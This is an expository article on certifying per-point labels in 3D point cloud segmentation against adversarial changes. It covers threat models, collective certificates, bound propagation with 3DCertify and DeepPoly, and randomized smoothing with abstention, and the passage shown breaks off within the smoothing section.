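# Certifying per-point labels in 3D point clouds: bound propagation, smoothing with abstention, and collective certificates from limited receptive fields

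## What does it mean to certify the labels of many points at once?

A point cloud is a set of points in three-dimensional space. LiDAR sensors, which measure distance with laser pulses, produce one on every sweep, and software can sample one from the surface of a digital object. Point cloud segmentation gives each point a label. In part segmentation, the cloud shows a single object and the labels name its parts, such as wing or chair leg. In scene segmentation, the cloud shows a whole scene, often a street, and the labels name classes such as road, car or pedestrian.

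Neural networks do both tasks, and in both, a small, well-chosen change to the input can produce a wrong output. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, list LiDAR perception among the driving tasks at risk. A robustness certificate is a proof that, for one given input, the network's output stays the same under every change in a specified set, called the threat model. Some certificates for point clouds, such as the one in *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain (2025)*, concern classification, where the whole cloud receives a single label. What to certify is less clear in segmentation, because the network gives thousands of labels from one scan, and an attacker who alters that scan once may change many of them together. A useful certificate therefore usually proves a minimum number of labels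 that will stay the same.

*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) treats segmentation as a function $f$ that takes $N$ points and returns $N$ labels. Below, $X$ is the point cloud, $f_n(X)$ is the label $f$ assigns to point $n$, and $\mathcal{B}(X)$ is the threat model, the set of altered clouds the attacker may choose from.

### What a certificate proves

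A certificate covers every input in the threat model, including those nobody has tested. *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) instead tests models trained on clean scans from two driving datasets, SemanticKITTI and nuScenes, on versions of the scans with eight kinds of corruption, including fog, snow and wet ground. The results show how well a model copes with those corruptions, but they cannot rule out that some untried alteration would make it label a pedestrian as road. Testing against known attacks has the same limitation. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) points out that stronger attacks have usually broken image recognition defences later.

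A missing certificate leaves a point undecided and is not evidence of a successful attack. Most verifiers use a simplified outer bound on the network's possible outputs, and that bound may include outputs that no real input produces.

Certificates also differ in how certain they are. 3DCertify, Lorenz and colleagues' verifier, is deterministic. It computes bounds on the network's outputs, and if the bounds leave only one possible label, the label holds without exception. Randomized smoothing is probabilistic. It replaces the network with a new model that returns whichever label the network gives most often under random noise. Sampling can only estimate those frequencies, so the proof has a small probability $\alpha$ of being wrong. Fischer and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.001 in their point cloud experiments. The risk of error comes only from sampling, so if the estimates are sound, the guarantee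 covers every allowed alteration.

*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) gives a weaker guarantee with a similar name. It assumes that alterations of an image are drawn at random from a chosen distribution, and proves that the network's output lies in a computed set with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. This suits sensor noise, but an attacker chooses alterations deliberately and may look for the ones that put the output outside that set.

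A certificate that a label stays the same does not show that the label is right. A model that labels every point "road" has perfectly stable labels but is useless. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) includes correctness in its image certificates by giving every misclassified pixel a robustness radius of zero. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) instead defines the attacker's goal as changing the model's own predictions, whether or not they are right. Both choices are legitimate, but their results are not directly interchangeable.

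### Four threat models

An attacker may move every point a little. Two common ways of limiting the movement are

$$\ell_2:\ \Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lVert x'_n-x_n\rVert_2^2\Big)^{1/2}\le\varepsilon
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\ell_\infty:\ \max_{n,j}\,|x'_{n,j}-x_{n,j}|\le\varepsilon ,$$

where $x_n$ is the original position of point $n$, $x'_n$ its new position, and $j$ runs over the three coordinates. The number $\varepsilon$ is the budget. Under $\ell_2$ all points share it; under $\ell_\infty$ every coordinate of every point gets the whole of it. The difference is large. Take a cloud of 2,048 points, scaled so that the farthest point lies at distance 1 from the centre, which is the format Fischer and colleagues used. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.17 lets the attacker move one point by 0.17, or all of them by about 0.004 each. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of only 0.01 lets all 6,144 coordinates shift by 0.01,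 which adds up to an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.78.

Or the attacker may apply one shared transformation to the whole cloud. Rotation by an angle $\theta$ about the vertical axis sends each point $(x,y,z)$ to

$$(x\cos\theta-y\sin\theta,\ \ x\sin\theta+y\cos\theta,\ \ z),$$

and the threat model contains every $\theta$ in a range such as $-10^\circ$ to $10^\circ$. Points far from the axis travel a long way: at distance 1, a turn of $10^\circ$ moves a point by 0.17. But the attacker controls one number instead of thousands of coordinates. A certificate for rotation therefore gives no protection against the displacement of a single point, and an $\ell_\infty$ certificate at 0.01 gives none against a $10^\circ$ turn.

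A limit on the number of altered points makes a different threat model. If $P$ is the original set of points and $P'$ the altered one, the attacker may choose any $P'$ with

$$|P'\setminus P|\le a\qquad\text{and}\qquad|P\setminus P'|\le d,$$

that is, at most $a$ new points and at most $d$ missing ones. Moving a point uses up one addition and one deletion, and it may move any distance. Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, keep separate budgets for additions and deletions in the same way, for the attributes and edges of a graph.

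The last threat model restricts where the attacker acts. Inside an attack region $A$, a part of space, anything may happen; outside it, nothing changes:

$$P'\setminus A=P\setminus A .$$

The size and position of the region $A$ replace a budget, though one can also limit the number of points inside. This is the closest match to a physical attack in which someone places an object beside a road. A solid object also hides whatever is behind it, so a realistic region has to include the object's shadow as seen from the sensor. The graph work similarly limits how many nodes the attacker controls. With that number and the budget per node fixed, the share of certified nodes eventually stopped falling as the total budget grew. Whether something similar happens in a LiDAR scan depends on how far a point's influence reaches, which can't be determined from the graph result.

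### Three guarantees

The plainest guarantee concerns one point. The label of point $n$ is stable if

$$\forall X'\in\mathcal{B}(X):\quad f_n(X')=f_n(X).$$

A proof of this is a per-point certificate. For the whole cloud, one can ask that every label be stable:

$$\forall X'\in\mathcal{B}(X)\ \ \forall n\in\{1,\dots,N\}:\quad f_n(X')=f_n(X).$$

That is usually too much to ask, since a single unstable point on the border between two parts is enough to break it. A more useful guarantee fixes a target set $T$, the points one cares about, and promises that at least $k$ of their labels survive:

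$$\min_{X'\in\mathcal{B}(X)}\ \sum_{n\in T}\mathbf{1}\big[f_n(X')=f_n(X)\big]\ \ge\ k .$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The sum is the number of labels that stay unchanged for one altered cloud, and the minimum is the smallest such number over all allowed altered clouds. This minimum is the collective count, and a proven lower bound on it is a collective certificate. If $T$ is the set of 40 points on a pedestrian and $k=30$, the formula means that no allowed attack changes more than ten of their labels.

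The order of the quantifiers matters here. Written out, the guarantee reads

$$\forall X'\in\mathcal{B}(X)\ \ \exists S\subseteq T,\ |S|\ge k:\quad f_n(X')=f_n(X)\ \text{ for all } n\in S .$$

The surviving set $S$ depends on the altered cloud, so it may differ from one attack to another. For example, one attack may preserve the labels on the pedestrian's legs and another those on the torso. Guaranteeing that a particular point keeps its label still requires a per-point certificate.

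Massena and colleagues distinguish the worst performance an attacker can cause with a given budget from the smallest budget that pushes performance below a given level. A collective certificate bounds the first quantity. Computing the certificate at increasing budgets gives a lower bound on the second.

### Why counting certified points is sound, and why the count is low

The obvious way to get a collective certificate is to count the points in $T$ that have a per-point certificate. Let $S$ be the set of those points, all certified for the same threat model. This naive count is sound because each certificate covers every altered cloud in $\mathcal{B}(X)$. All labels in $S$ are therefore unchanged on every such cloud, so the minimum number of unchanged labels in $T$ is at least $|S|$.

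This argument depends on two conditions. First, the certificates must share the same threat model. If one point has a certificate for rotations and another for $\ell_2$ movements, the two hold together only for alterations in both sets. Second, if the certificates are probabilistic, their combined chance of error must be controlled. If 2,048 certificates each fail with probability up to 0.001, the sum of those probabilities can exceed 2, so it gives no guarantee that all of them hold at once. Fischer and colleagues correct for this, so that all the labels their method returns hold jointly with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

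So the naive count never promises too much. It often promises far too little. Suppose that an attacker has three altered versions of an aeroplane's point cloud to choose from, and that four labels matter:

| Altered cloud | Left wing | Right wing | Tail | Fuselage | Labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change near the left wing | changed | kept | kept | kept | 3 |
| Change near the right wing | kept | changed | kept | kept | 3 |
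| Change near the tail | kept | kept | changed | kept | 3 |

The naive count is the number of columns in which every entry is "kept". Only the fuselage column qualifies, so the count is 1. The collective count is the smallest number of "kept" entries in any row, which is 3. The naive count is lower because it combines the changes from all three clouds, the first to the left wing, the second to the right wing and the third to the tail, although the network receives only one cloud. With a hundred labels and a hundred such attacks, each changing a different label, the naive count would be 0 and the collective count 99.

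Schuchardt and colleagues put the same point as an inequality. Write $\mathbb{H}^{(n)}$ for the set of altered inputs on which a per-point certificate proves label $n$ unchanged. Such a certificate is a base certificate when it serves as an ingredient of a collective one. Then

$$\min_{X'}\sum_{n\in T}\mathbf{1}\big[f_n(X')=f_n(X)\big]\ \ge\ \min_{X'}\sum_{n\in T}\mathbf{1}\big[X'\in\mathbb{H}^{(n)}\big]\ \ge\ \sum_{n\in T}\min_{X'}\mathbf{1}\big[X'\in\mathbb{H}^{(n)}\big],$$

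with $X'$ ranging over $\mathcal{B}(X)$ each time. On the left is the true collective count. In the middle is what the base certificates prove when the attacker must commit to one input. On the right is the naive count, where the minimum sits inside the sum and the attacker gets a fresh choice for every point.

The middle term can be no better than the right-hand one. Suppose each base certificate gives only a distance $r_n$ and guarantees label $n$ for every input within $r_n$ of the original. An attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can choose any input at distance $\varepsilon$, and no certificate with $r_n\le\varepsilon$ covers that input. Both terms then equal the number of points with $r_n>\varepsilon$. The wings and tail in the table may well be safe from a joint attack, but the distances alone don't show that they are sensitive in different places.

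To do better, the proof needs more information about the network, such as each label's receptive field, the part of the input that can influence it. An optimisation over a single shared attack can then use the fact that distant labels respond to different changes. For images, Massena and colleagues instead bound how far the whole vector of output scores can move, and an attack that changes many pixels' labels must stay within that bound.

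### Which points to count after an attack

The formulas above compare the label of point $n$ before and after. They assume that $n$ refers to the same point both times, which is not obvious, because a point cloud is a set and its order in memory is arbitrary. If a wing point and a tail point swap rows in the array, a row-by-row comparison shows two changed labels even though the aeroplane has not changed.

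Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, give a definition that handles this. A task is equivariant when a transformation of the input calls for a matching transformation of the output: if the points change order, the labels should change order with them. Their rule is to undo the transformation before comparing. With $g$ for a transformation such as a reordering and $g^{-1}$ for its reverse, a prediction is robust up to a tolerance $\delta$ if

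$$\max_{X'}\ \max_{g}\ d_{\text{out}}\big(f(X),\ g^{-1}\!\bullet f(g\bullet X')\big)\le\delta\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad d_{\text{in}}(X,X')\le\varepsilon .$$

Here $d_{\text{in}}$ measures the change to the input, $d_{\text{out}}$ measures the difference between predictions, and the dot means "apply the transformation to". If $d_{\text{out}}$ counts differing labels, at least $N-\delta$ labels stay the same. Rotating an object does not change the class labels of its points (a point on a wing should still be labeled "wing"), so no rotation has to be undone in the output.

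One must put the labels back in their original order before selecting those in the target set $T$. Suppose $T$ contains only point 3, and the reordering has moved that point to row 7. Reading row 3 before restoring the order returns some other point's label.

In practice this often requires no extra work. If the network is equivariant, robustness under this definition is provably equivalent to ordinary robustness. A certificate for small movements then also covers small movements followed by any reordering. The definition applies to segmentation, but the paper's point cloud experiments are on object classification.

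That framework treats a cloud as a fixed number of points. The extension to added and deleted points is a derivation from its rule of comparing like with like, and not a published result. Match every point that the attacker left in place to itself, and count

$$\big|\{\,p\in T\cap P' : \text{the label of } p \text{ is the same in } P' \text{ as in } P\,\}\big| .$$

Only a point present both before and after the attack can keep its label, so added points never count as survivors and deleted points count as lost. If the attacker deletes at most $d$ points and changes at most $c$ labels among those that remain, at least $|T|-d-c$ points in $T$ survive. For an attack region $A$, $T$ should contain only points outside $A$, because the attacker can delete every point inside. These certificates do not limit the labels of added points, so a certificate that every real car keeps its label does not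 exclude a phantom car made of new points.

Moved points complicate the comparison of labels before and after a change. When all points move slightly, each keeps its identity, and its label at the new position is compared with its original label. When a move is treated as a deletion and an addition, the original point counts as lost. A deeper difficulty, as Fischer and colleagues note, is that a point may mean something different once it moves onto another part of the object. If a point slides from the seat of a chair onto a leg, "leg" may be the right answer. A proof that the point stays "seat" then certifies the wrong label.

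### How to read the reported numbers

The certified ratio is the number of labels proven to survive divided by the number of points in $T$, whether or not the labels are correct. Certified point accuracy counts only correct labels. If $y_n$ is the true label of point $n$, it is a proven lower bound on

$$\min_{X'\in\mathcal{B}(X)}\ \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{n\in T}\mathbf{1}\big[f_n(X')=y_n\big].$$

Lorenz and colleagues report the percentage of correctly classified points, rather than of all points, that provably keep their label. If a model labels 80% of points correctly and certifies 95% of those, its certified point accuracy over all points is 76%.

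Accuracy favours common classes. In a cloud with 95 road points and 5 pedestrian points, labelling everything "road" gives 95% accuracy. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) corrects for this by scoring each class separately and averaging the scores. A class's score is the number of points that have that class in both the prediction and the truth, divided by the number that have it in either. The same model scores 0.95 for road and 0 for pedestrian, so its mIoU is 0.475. An mIoU reported beside a certificate may not itself be certified. Schuchardt and colleagues, for example, use it in their work on localized smoothing to measure prediction quality before any attack. A worst-case mIoU is harder to obtain than a worst-case accuracy because changing one label can affect the scores of two classes.

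The abstention rate is the share of points that the model leaves unlabeled because their labels are unstable under noise. It should be reported with accuracy, since a model that labels nothing makes no mistakes. In one setting on ShapeNet, a collection of 3D object models, Fischer and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 0.62 and an abstention rate of 0.32. With abstentions counted as misses, the remaining points, about 6%, have labels that are provably stable but wrong.

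## How does bound propagation prove part labels, and what stops it at larger scenes?

Bound propagation produces per-point certificates without sampling. It starts from a set containing every altered input in the threat model and computes, layer by layer, a set containing every value the neurons could take. In 3DCertify, Lorenz and colleagues applied this method to part segmentation and certified labels for single objects rotated about the vertical axis.

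### From an angle to bounds on the coordinates

An attacker who rotates an object chooses a single angle $\theta$, but the network receives coordinates that depend on that angle through sines and cosines. Straight lines are much easier to carry through a network than curves. 3DCertify therefore encloses each coordinate between two parallel lines, using a first-order Taylor expansion around the midpoint $t$ of the angle range:

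$$f(p,\theta)=f(p,t)+(\theta-t)\,f'(p,t)+R,\qquad R=\tfrac12(\theta-t)^2 f''(p,\xi).$$

Here $f(p,\theta)$ is the rotated position of point $p$, the derivatives are with respect to the angle, and $\xi$ is some unknown angle between $t$ and $\theta$. The first two terms are linear in $\theta$. To bound the remainder $R$, the verifier replaces $\theta$ and $\xi$ with the whole range of angles and calculates with intervals instead of numbers. The resulting interval may be wider than necessary, but it always contains the true remainder. Adding the interval's two ends to the linear terms gives the upper and lower lines.

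Lorenz and colleagues work this out for the point $(1,1,1)$ and rotations about the $z$-axis between $-90^\circ$ and $90^\circ$. The midpoint is 0, so with angles in radians the rotated coordinates are

$$x'=1-\theta+\tfrac12\theta^2(\sin\xi-\cos\xi),\qquad y'=1+\theta+\tfrac12\theta^2(-\sin\xi-\cos\xi),\qquad z'=1.$$

Over this range the cosine lies in $[0,1]$ and the sine in $[-1,1]$, so interval arithmetic puts both brackets in $[-2,1]$. The factor $\theta^2$ lies in $[0,\pi^2/4]$. Both remainders therefore lie in $[-\pi^2/4,\ \pi^2/8]$, or roughly $-2.47$ to $1.23$, and the bounds on the first coordinate are

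$$1-\theta-2.47\ \le\ x'\ \le\ 1-\theta+1.23 .$$

These bounds are correct but very loose. At $\theta=0$ the point has not moved, so $x'$ is exactly 1, but the bounds allow anything from $-1.47$ to $2.23$. Repeating the calculation for a range of $\pm5^\circ$, which the paper does not do, puts both remainders between $-0.0042$ and 0.

The improvement is so large because the remainder contains the square of the distance from the midpoint, and halving the range cuts that square to a quarter. 3DCertify can therefore split a wide range into pieces, expand around the midpoint of each, and run a separate proof for each piece. A label proved for every piece holds for the whole range. On 64-point object classification, the verifier certified 93.5% of correctly classified objects for $\pm3^\circ$ without splitting, and 96.7% for $\pm20^\circ$ with pieces of $2^\circ$.

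Splitting takes little computation only when the attacker controls few numbers. Covering rotations of $\pm5^\circ$ about all three axes in $2^\circ$ pieces already takes $5\times5\times5=125$ proofs. If 64 points can move independently, halving the range of each of their 192 coordinates would create $2^{192}$ pieces.

Lorenz and colleagues also built a slower alternative, DeepG3D, which finds the lines by sampling and optimisation. It extends a method for rotated images, and its lines approach the best possible ones as the number of samples grows. For a combination of twisting, tapering and rotation, DeepG3D certified the same share of objects as the Taylor method but took 65 seconds to compute its bounds, compared with 65 milliseconds.

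### Through the layers to a label

For the network itself, 3DCertify uses DeepPoly, a verifier that Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) introduced for image classifiers in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. For each neuron, DeepPoly keeps one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound in terms of earlier neurons, along with an interval of possible values.

Layers that compute weighted sums are already linear and need no approximation. The difficulty comes from functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If the input $x$ to a ReLU can lie anywhere between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, DeepPoly uses the upper bound

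$$\max(0,x)\ \le\ \frac{u\,(x-l)}{u-l}.$$

It uses either 0 or $x$ as the lower bound, whichever encloses the smaller area. Keeping both would be more precise, but the number of constraints could grow rapidly from layer to layer.

A small network from Singh and colleagues' paper shows what the linear bounds add. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between $-1$ and 1. The first layer computes $a=x_1+x_2$ and $b=x_1-x_2$, which both lie in $[-2,2]$. After the ReLU, their values are at most $a/2+1$ and $b/2+1$. The next neuron adds the two, and its value $s$ satisfies

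$$s\ \le\ \frac{a}{2}+1+\frac{b}{2}+1\ =\ x_1+2\ \le\ 3 .$$

Intervals alone would give a maximum of $2+2=4$ instead of the true maximum of 2, because they don't track that $a$ and $b$ depend on the same inputs. Substituting back to the inputs removes part of the error, and the ReLU approximation causes the rest.

At the output, the verifier compares scores in the same way. Let $z_{n,k}(\theta)$ be the score, or logit, of class $k$ at point $n$, and let $c$ be the point's original label. The certificate requires a positive lower bound on every margin:

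$$\min_{\theta}\ \big(z_{n,c}(\theta)-z_{n,k}(\theta)\big)>0\qquad\text{for every class } k\neq c .$$

Bounding the difference between the two scores directly is better than bounding each score separately. In the small network, one output lies in $[1,5.5]$ and the other in $[0,2]$. These intervals overlap, so they don't show which output is larger. But the first output minus the second is $s+1$, and $s$ is never negative, so the first is always larger by at least 1.

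In segmentation the verifier repeats this check for each point. Counting thousands of these deterministic certificates requires no correction for accumulated error.

### The pooled feature

Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, proposed one network design for object classification, part segmentation and scene segmentation. The order of the points has no effect on its results. In the segmentation version that Lorenz and colleagues certified, the same small network processes every point separately and produces features of 64, 128 and 256 numbers in successive layers. A further layer gives each point 128 numbers, and max pooling takes the largest value of each over the whole cloud:

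$$g_j=\max_{n}\ \psi_j(x_n),\qquad j=1,\dots,128,$$

where $\psi_j(x_n)$ is the $j$-th of these numbers at point $n$. The network then attaches a copy of the global feature $g=(g_1,\dots,g_{128})$ to each point's own 448 numbers. Three more layers turn the combined 576 numbers into scores for the parts. A point's label thus depends on its own position and on a summary of the entire object. DeepPoly could not handle the copying and joining of features, so Lorenz and colleagues added bounds for both operations.

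Max pooling causes the largest loss of precision. Image classifiers usually pool a few values at a time, while PointNet pools one value for every point in the cloud. DeepPoly's lower bound for the maximum is the input with the largest lower bound, which is sound because the maximum is at least as large as any input. Its upper bound is a constant, the largest value that any input could reach. This bound doesn't capture how the pooled feature depends on the angle, and later layers cannot recover that dependence.

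Take $y=\max\{x_1,x_2\}$ with $x_1\in[-1,\,0.25]$ and $x_2\in[0,1]$, the example Lorenz and colleagues use. DeepPoly gives $x_2\le y\le 1$. 3DCertify considers the two possible cases, $y=x_1$ and $y=x_2$, and computes their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains both. The hull supplies two upper bounds:

$$y\le 0.2+0.2x_1+x_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad y\le 0.25+0.75x_2 .$$

Over the allowed inputs, the first upper bound can reach 1.25 and the second only 1, so the verifier keeps the second, giving $x_2\le y\le 0.25+0.75x_2$. At $x_2=0$ the gap between the lower and upper bounds shrinks from 1 to 0.25, and the upper bound now depends on $x_2$. If one input is certain to exceed all the others, the verifier sets $y$ equal to that input, which is exact.

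The computation needed to find a convex hull grows exponentially with the number of inputs. 3DCertify therefore pools small groups first and then pools the results. For 16 values, it can take the maximum of each group of eight and then the larger of the two maxima. With groups of eight, 64 points need two rounds and 1,024 points need four, and each round can loosen the bounds. On 64-point clouds, groups of 4, 8 and 12 all certified 93.5% of objects, with average running times of 56, 76 and 119 seconds. Larger groups took more than three hours per cloud.

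### Certified part labels on ShapeNet-Part

Lorenz and colleagues tested segmentation on ShapeNet-Part, a set of object models with labelled parts. Their network took 64 points per object and reached an intersection over union of 0.82. They split the angle range into pieces of $5^\circ$ and measured how many correctly labelled points provably kept their label under rotation about the vertical axis:

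| Bounds on the rotation | Certified at ±5° | Certified at ±10° |
|---|---|---|
| Separate interval for each coordinate | 44.1% | 32.2% |
| Intervals with finer implicit splitting | 50.5% | 46.5% |
| DeepG3D | 96.6% | 95.7% |
| Taylor bounds | 96.5% | 95.6% |

The interval method lets every coordinate vary on its own, so it must also account for distorted objects that no rotation can produce. The linear bounds tie all the points to one angle, which more than doubles the share of certified labels. With 1,024 points per object, 3DCertify still certified 95.5% at $\pm5^\circ$.

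Lorenz and colleagues report the intersection over union but not the point accuracy, so the certified share of all points cannot be calculated from these percentages. The rotation is also easy to certify because it has a single parameter. In object classification, the certified share fell from 95.7% for $\pm60^\circ$ about one axis to 58.7% for $\pm5^\circ$ about all three. Loose bounds may not be the only reason for this drop. Lorenz and colleagues cite an attack on point cloud classifiers that succeeded 95% of the time with three-axis rotations of at most $2.81^\circ$.

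The certified ratio is a naive count, but splitting makes a slightly better collective certificate possible. The following is a derivation and not a published result. Let $C_i$ be the set of points whose labels the verifier certifies on piece $i$ of the angle range. The naive count keeps only the points certified on every piece, but an attacker can use just one angle, and that angle lies in one piece. So

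$$\text{labels kept}\ \ge\ \min_i |C_i|\ \ge\ \Big|\bigcap_i C_i\Big| .$$

Suppose one of 64 points fails only between $-5^\circ$ and $0^\circ$, and another only between $0^\circ$ and $5^\circ$. The naive count is 62, while the collective certificate guarantees 63. The gain on ShapeNet-Part at $\pm5^\circ$ could be at most 3.5 percentage points, because the naive count already reaches 96.5%.

### Why larger clouds are harder

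The bounds tend to loosen as the pooling layer grows. Lorenz and colleagues measured this on ModelNet40, a collection of object models for classification, using rotations of $\pm3^\circ$ without splitting:

| Points per object | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly's max-pool bound | 95.1% | 94.0% | 91.3% | 72.2% | 51.1% | 39.3% | 28.1% |
| 3DCertify's max-pool bound | 97.5% | 94.0% | 93.5% | 81.1% | 66.7% | 49.4% | 37.1% |

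The improved bound helps most on larger clouds, but it only slows the decline. The 37.1% for 1,024 points is a share of objects, while the 95.5% for segmentation at the same size is a share of points. The segmentation network also pools 128 features instead of 1,024, and its tests used splitting. The experiments do not show how much each difference contributes to the gap.

Training can offset much of the loss. Lorenz and colleagues tested $\ell_\infty$ point movements of up to 0.01. With ordinary training, 3DCertify certified no objects with either 64 or 256 points. They then trained networks on interval bounds, which penalises outputs that an attacker might reach. This raised the certified share to 91.4% for 64 points, while accuracy fell from 85.7% to 77.6%. A network for 2,048 points, trained the same way, reached 94.9% certification and 77.4% accuracy. These $\ell_\infty$ results all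 concern object classification, so they provide no certificate for part labels when points move independently.

A later verifier made the pooling bound cheaper. Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced the convex hull with a formula. Let $x_i$ be the input with the largest upper bound $u_i$, let $l_i$ be its lower bound, and let $u_j$ be the second-largest upper bound. Unless $x_i$ is certain to be the maximum, their bound is

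$$y\ \le\ u_j+\frac{u_i-u_j}{u_i-l_i}\,(x_i-l_i).$$

For the two-neuron example, the formula again gives $0.25+0.75x_2$, without computing a hull. On ordinarily trained PointNet classifiers, with each coordinate allowed to move by up to 0.005, it certified 47.7% of 64-point objects, compared with 40.7% for 3DCertify, and took 37 seconds per object instead of 96. At 256 points, both methods certified only 4.5% of objects.

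Time is also a problem. The faster method needed 200 seconds for a 256-point object. If the time grew only in proportion to the number of points, a LiDAR scan of 100,000 points would take almost 22 hours. This rough estimate is optimistic, because the time more than doubled when the number of points doubled from 128 to 256.

3DCertify also cannot handle PointNet's T-Nets, subnetworks that compute a matrix from the whole cloud and multiply each point's features by it. Both the matrix and the features change when the input changes, so the verifier has to bound a product of two uncertain numbers. Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *3DVerifier*, solved this with linear bounds. If $a$ lies in $[l_a,u_a]$ and $b$ in $[l_b,u_b]$, then

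$$l_b a+l_a b-l_a l_b\ \le\ ab\ \le\ u_b a+l_a b-l_a u_b .$$

The left inequality follows from $(a-l_a)(b-l_b)\ge0$ and the right one from $(a-l_a)(u_b-b)\ge0$. T-Nets are worth the added difficulty because 13-layer classifiers had a training accuracy of 81.3% with them and 74.1% without.

3DVerifier handles objects of up to 1,024 points, but Mu and colleagues report only classification results. In their printed bound for max pooling, they wrongly assume that the maximum never exceeds the input with the largest upper bound. In the two-neuron example, this gives $y\le x_2$, which is false when $x_1=0.25$ and $x_2=0$. If the software uses the bound as printed, its certificates for networks with max pooling are not proofs. The product bounds and the results for average pooling do not depend on this bound. On a nine-layer, 64-point network with average pooling, 3DVerifier certified an average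 $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.0044, compared with 0.0034 for 3DCertify, in about a tenth of the time.

In the 3DCertify paper, Lorenz and colleagues report that their Taylor method scales to real-world clouds of up to 300,000 points, and cite the driving dataset KITTI. In the appendix, however, they timed only the computation of bounds on the transformed coordinates. For a rotation of 300,000 points, this took 0.104 seconds with the Taylor method and 1,502 seconds with DeepG3D. They did not pass these bounds through a network or certify any labels. This first step is therefore fast enough for a LiDAR scan, but the difficulties with pooling arise afterwards.

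Global pooling would remain a problem even with perfect bounds. Every point receives the same pooled feature, so a single point that raises the maximum of some $\psi_j$ changes an input used to predict every label in the cloud. In a street scene, a point beside a parked car could in principle affect the label of a pedestrian 50 metres away. The architecture has no maximum distance of influence that a proof could use, although networks that combine only nearby points can have one.

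### Sampling the outputs instead

Deterministic verifiers have similar trouble with large image segmentation networks. Hashemi and colleagues tried two of them, α,β-CROWN and NNV, on networks with 5 to 15 million parameters, and both ran out of memory on a machine with 512 GB of RAM. Their own method treats the network as a black box and estimates the set of possible outputs from samples.

The method first draws 4,000 altered versions of an image from a chosen distribution and records the network's scores for every pixel. It reduces these scores to their main directions of variation and forms the convex hull of the 4,000 results. Because the hull only approximates the possible outputs, the method then draws 8,000 more altered images and measures how far each one's scores lie from their projection onto the hull. It scales these errors so that different scores are comparable, then enlarges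 the hull by the second-largest error. A pixel counts as robust if its original label has the highest score throughout the enlarged set.

The guarantee is that, with 99.7% confidence, the set contains the network's outputs for at least 99.9% of altered images drawn from the same distribution. The computation took 18.3 minutes on average for a street image of 720 by 960 pixels. In a check on one image with a million fresh samples, the outputs for about three fell outside the set.

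The guarantee does not cover the worst case, because when many values can vary, a simple attack can fit inside the remaining 0.1% of altered images. One experiment let 41,472 pixels vary in three colour channels, giving 124,416 independent values. If an attack works only when ten particular values all lie in the upper half of their ranges, a uniformly sampled image meets that condition with probability $2^{-10}$, or just under 0.1%. The guarantee could hold even if every such image changed a pixel's label.

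On street images from the Cityscapes dataset, a simpler version of the method left 0.064% of pixels undecided, while randomized smoothing left 7% undecided at the same $\ell_2$ radius of 0.17. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the simpler version's sampled guarantee covered only 99% of randomly drawn alterations of the original network's input. The smoothing guarantee covered every alteration within the radius, including deliberate ones, but for a smoothed version of the network.

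## How does randomized smoothing certify thousands of points, and why does it abstain?

Randomized smoothing runs the network many times on noisy copies of the cloud and counts how often each point receives each label. It does not analyze the network's layers, so it avoids the loose bounds that global pooling causes. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) derived the best guarantee such frequencies can give for a classifier. Fischer and colleagues extended the method to segmentation with SegCertify, an algorithm that leaves a point unlabelled if its label fluctuates too much under noise.

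### From noise to a radius

Let $X$ be the cloud written as one long list of coordinates, and let $\epsilon$ be Gaussian noise that shifts each coordinate independently with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p$ be the probability that the network gives point $n$ the label $c$ on the noisy cloud $X+\epsilon$. The smoothed model returns the most probable label for each point. An attacker who moves the points by $\delta$ changes the noisy cloud to $X+\delta+\epsilon$, and the certificate has to bound how far $p$ can fall.

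The certificate must hold for any network, so only the set of noisy clouds that receive label $c$ matters. That set has probability $p$ before the attack. Among all sets with probability $p$, the worst one loses the most probability when the noise shifts by $\delta$. The shift makes clouds further in the direction of $\delta$ more likely and clouds on the other side less likely, so the worst set contains every cloud up to some cut-off along $\delta$ and none beyond it.

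Let $\Phi(t)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse. The cut-off must lie at distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $X$ for the set to have probability $p$. The attack moves the centre of the noise towards the cut-off by $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$, so the probability of label $c$ is afterwards at least

$$\Phi\!\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\Big).$$

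Label $c$ remains the most probable one while this value exceeds one half, which holds whenever

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2< R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

For $\sigma=0.25$, a label with $p=0.95$ has a radius of 0.41 and a label with $p=0.75$ has a radius of 0.169. Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius can be certified without more information about the network. The argument uses only the network's outputs, so T-Nets and max pooling cause no difficulty.

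### One threshold for every point

One way to apply this to segmentation is to treat the complete labelling of a cloud as a single label. Suppose each of 2,048 points keeps its label in 99.9% of noisy runs, independently of the others. All the points keep their labels in only $0.999^{2048}$, or about 13%, of runs. No complete labelling has a majority, so the method certifies nothing.

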